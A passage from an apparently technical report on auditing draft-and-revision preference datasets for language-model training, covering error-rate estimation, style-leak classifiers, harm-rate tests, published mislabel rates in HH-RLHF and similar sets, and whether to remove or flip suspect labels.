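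An auditor can also keep checking pairs until the estimate is precise enough. The ordinary formula isn't valid when the auditor repeatedly checks the result to decide whether to stop, so this approach needs a confidence sequence, a range that stays valid however often the auditor looks. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tested such methods on 301,353 labels for names in news text, of which 1.2% were wrong. Two methods stopped after a median of 281 and 293 labels, respectively. Another had a median of 233, but a quarter of its runs didn't reach the target precision within 5,000 labels. Auditing revision pairs would probably take longer, because higher error rates require larger samples for the same margin of error.

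Checking suspicious pairs helps find errors, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are. A human audit in *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations for judges, found that the remaining bad labels were concentrated among the pairs with the highest Elo ratings. Elo is a rating system from chess, and a high rating here presumably means that judges often get the pair wrong. Developers can also check pairs like these but should leave them out of the estimated error rate.

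### Testing whether style gives the label away

A developer can check with little compute whether a model could learn the labels from style alone. The developer trains a small classifier to pick the revision out of each pair without seeing the prompt, then tests it on other pairs. Accuracy near 50% means the revisions have no obvious common style, and accuracy near 100% means a reward model could predict almost every label without reading the prompt.

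The classifier should receive both responses together. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a similar classifier to recognise preferred responses, and it was 5 to 15 points less accurate when given one response at a time.

A high score doesn't prove that style is the problem, because quality can also be visible without the prompt. Sound reasoning, for example, is often recognisable on its own. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that reward models choosing among mathematical solutions did almost as well without the question. In one test with 16 solutions per problem, removing the question lowered the average score by only 0.4 points.

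The audit sample can help show whether the classifier relies on style or quality to identify revisions. Where annotators saw no difference, quality can't help it identify the revision, and where they preferred the draft, picking the better response would give the wrong answer. If the classifier still identifies the revision 90% of the time in both groups, it must be using something else, such as length or stock phrases.

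Simple statistics are also useful. In the human comparisons examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and about 72% to 73% of each group contained refusals. A much larger gap in a revision dataset would be a warning sign. The developer could then remove the suspected clue and train the classifier again. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* reports a similar check, in which dropping the roughly 5% of rows from sources that nearly always had the same label lowered a word-based predictor's score from 0.740 to 0.719.

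No published study appears to have trained a classifier to pick out revisions in a preference dataset, so this test remains a proposal.

### Revising answers that are already right

Another inexpensive test measures the harm rate directly. The developer collects drafts known to be right, sends them through the same revision loop that produced the dataset, and counts how many come out wrong. If 20 of 400 do, the harm rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. If 90% of the dataset's original drafts were right, about 4.5% of all its pairs contain a harmful revision.

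The test drafts should come from the model that wrote the dataset's drafts, and the prompts should be similar to the dataset's, because harm rates vary widely between tasks. For open-ended writing, the developer can start with responses that several readers rated excellent and have other readers compare them blind with the revisions. The test should also include some wrong answers. Otherwise a reviser that never changes anything would get a perfect score, and the developer would lack the recovery rate needed to calculate the mislabelled share.

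The "known" answers must also be reliable. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that BIRD, a popular set of database questions, has errors in more than half of its annotations.

Researchers have tested revisers this way, as Gao, Yang and Yang did with correct programs. But nobody appears to have published the test as an audit of a preference dataset, so this use of it is also a proposal.

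### Error rates in well-known datasets

No published audit seems to cover a large dataset of drafts and revisions. Audits of ordinary preference datasets give some idea of what to expect when people or models have actually compared the responses.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduced the reward-gap method in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the models' reward gaps for each pair (the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's). The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels.

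They then compared the labels on held-out pairs with GPT-4's choices. GPT-4 agreed with the label on only 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest gaps. One pair with a gap near zero consisted of two almost identical questions about what kind of running programme the user wanted.

This method could fail badly if the labels assume every revision is an improvement, because all ten reward models could learn to favor the style of revisions and score them above the originals even when they made the output worse.

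In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an outside reward model to check five open datasets. In four of them, the model scored the chosen response higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The rate was higher for the fifth, which contains only code.

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding labels that conflict with those on similar prompts. For each pair, it finds the 15 nearest prompts, shows a model one of these neighbours as an example, and measures how the example changes the probability the model gives to the recorded label. It flags pairs with unusually large changes in either direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compares each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicts it most. In HH-RLHF, Gemini judged the label to be at fault in 32.4% of flagged pairs and 14.9% of randomly chosen ones.

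| Audit | Dataset | Checked by | Labels in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | HH-RLHF | Three people | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | HH-RLHF | Ten reward models | about 25% |
| Song and colleagues | HH-RLHF, training pairs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.9% |
| Song and colleagues | HH-RLHF, test pairs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.4% |
| Djuhera and colleagues | TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer | One reward model | 20–30% |

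These figures depend heavily on the reviewer. When Song and colleagues had two models besides Gemini review the suspicious test pairs, all three agreed on only 48% of them. Gemini had confirmed 191 errors, but at least two models confirmed only 118, and all three confirmed only 38.

A doubtful label also doesn't always mean the rejected response is better. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026) checked 100 pairs from WebArbiter, a dataset of actions by web-browsing agents, and found that 30 of the rejected actions were valid alternatives. The same check found 12 such actions in the paper's own dataset. Many of these pairs may be closer to ties than to reversed preferences.

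### Removing bad pairs or flipping them

After finding suspicious pairs, a developer can remove them or flip their labels, so that the rejected response becomes the chosen one. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared both approaches in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets with 13 methods and trained Llama3-8B on each version with DPO. The table shows the average reward that the trained models' responses received from a reward model not used in the cleaning.

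| How the method chose pairs | Action | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | – | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o preferred the rejected response | Remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| | Flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Smallest reward gaps | Remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| | Flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| All six reward models disagreed with the label | Remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
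| | Flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Most of the six disagreed with the label | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| | Flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Smallest gaps in instruction-following difficulty | Remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| | Flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |
| Unsuitable instruction-following difficulty | Remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Prompt not among the 6,000 most complex | Remove | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
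| Prompt not in a varied set of 6,000 | Remove | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Anthropic-HH is another name for HH-RLHF. Instruction-following difficulty measures how much the prompt helps a model predict the response.

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest reward on all four datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, it raised the average reward from 6.32 to 8.48, while flipping the same pairs lowered it to 3.18. Removal did better than flipping in 16 of the table's 20 direct comparisons, and flipping did better than no cleaning in only three.

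The majority vote also worked well in other settings. With Llama3-8B, removing data this way raised the reward in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and preference-training algorithm. With four other models trained by DPO, it raised the reward in 11 of 16 cases. Scoring all of Anthropic-HH took under six hours on four high-end processors.

### Why flipping is riskier

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs. A cleaning method flags 100 of them, and 60 of those are mislabelled, as are 5% of the other 900. The dataset starts with 105 wrong labels, or 10.5%. Removing the flagged pairs reduces the share to 5%. Flipping their labels corrects 60 but reverses 40 that were right, so 8.5% of the labels are still wrong. Flipping would give a cleaner dataset than removal only if more than 95% of the flagged labels were wrong.

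Flipping also doesn't help when both responses in a pair are bad. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority had flagged and 50 that it hadn't. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the product. The responses tended to be generic or invented, so the model had little to learn from either order.

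Results on other data are more favourable to flipping. Wang and colleagues trained a better reward model on the fifth of HH-RLHF with the lowest reward gaps after flipping its labels. In *RLTHF* (2025), flipping 25% of HH-RLHF's labels raised the trained model's win rate against its starting point from 51.0% to 55.7%. Flipping 20% of the labels in a summarisation dataset raised it from 59.4% to 60.2%. Flipping by vote also helped on HH-RLHF in PrefCleanBench, perhaps because many of that dataset's labels are clearly reversed. Removal can help there too, as *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) got a better trained model by using only the more reliable pairs.

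Song and colleagues tried both deleting and correcting errors that Gemini had confirmed. The model trained on the original HH-RLHF data ranked 68.45% of test pairs in the labelled order. Deleting the confirmed errors raised this to 68.76%. Flipping the reversed labels instead, and deleting only pairs with two faulty responses, gave 68.96%. The two methods differed by about 17 test pairs, with one full training run for each, so they did about equally well.

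If a developer only removes harmful revisions, every remaining pair still marks the revision as chosen, and a model can still learn to prefer the style of revisions. This is another reason to flip confirmed errors, since flipped pairs give the model examples in which the revision is rejected. The safest policy is probably to flip a label when a test or answer key shows that the revision did harm, and to remove the pair when judges only doubt the label. In the small trusted sets for their experiments, Qu and colleagues flipped a label only when three different models all judged it wrong. Even unanimous agreement may not justify flipping, since flipping on a unanimous vote lowered the reward on three of PrefCleanBench's four datasets. PLC-DPO, the method from Cho and colleagues, keeps every pair and so avoids a permanent choice between flipping and removing.

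Removing pairs for any reason can also change which tasks a model learns. Djuhera and colleagues first kept only pairs with good prompts and high rewards, and the resulting Llama model scored 79.4% on instruction following, compared with 80.4% for one trained on TuluDPO. Adding back 20,000 pairs, some with weaker prompts, raised the score to 81.1%. In the earlier example of easy and hard prompts, keeping only real corrections would leave 280 hard prompts and 35 easy ones.

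### What PrefCleanBench leaves open

PrefCleanBench has no true labels, so it can't show how many of the removed pairs were mislabelled. Two of the methods kept only 6,000 prompts without checking any labels, and both still raised the reward on three of the four datasets. A higher reward is therefore weak evidence that a method found wrong labels. The reward model that scored the results may also tend to prefer the same responses as the six that voted.

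On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six reward models rejected cut the reward to 3.27, while removing all the pairs that a majority rejected raised it to 8.48. This is especially hard to explain because the larger set includes every pair in the smaller one. Two other reward models ranked the trained models the same way, so the scoring probably isn't the cause. Yeh and Li don't explain the result or report how much scores vary between training runs.

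None of the four datasets pairs drafts with their revisions, so the results may not carry over to assumed labels. Majority voting is a sensible method to try first, but a developer should test it on pairs from the audit sample before applying it to the whole dataset.

### Faults that neither people nor judges notice

An audit counts only the faults its checkers recognise. Song and colleagues examined 8,433 responses in HelpSteer2 that had the top rating for helpfulness. Their method flagged 70 suspicious comparisons between these responses and similar ones with poor ratings, and Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 18. The faults included invented citations and wrong dates. Song and colleagues suggest that raters favoured fluent, well-formatted text. In *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three annotators checked 50 chosen answers from a filtered part of HH-RLHF and found more than 40% factually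 wrong.

Later checkers caught those errors, but every checker may miss others. Suppose a revision of medical advice drops a warning about a rare drug interaction. Three readers who don't know about it may all prefer the shorter version, and a judge model with the same gap will agree with them. Their agreement would make the wrong label look more reliable.

A developer can estimate how many faults the checkers miss by planting faults in some of the audited responses. If the checkers catch half of the planted faults, finding no real faults in a sample of 300 pairs puts the error rate below about 2% instead of 1%. This correction assumes real faults are as easy to notice as planted ones, and a developer can only plant the kinds of fault that someone has thought of.
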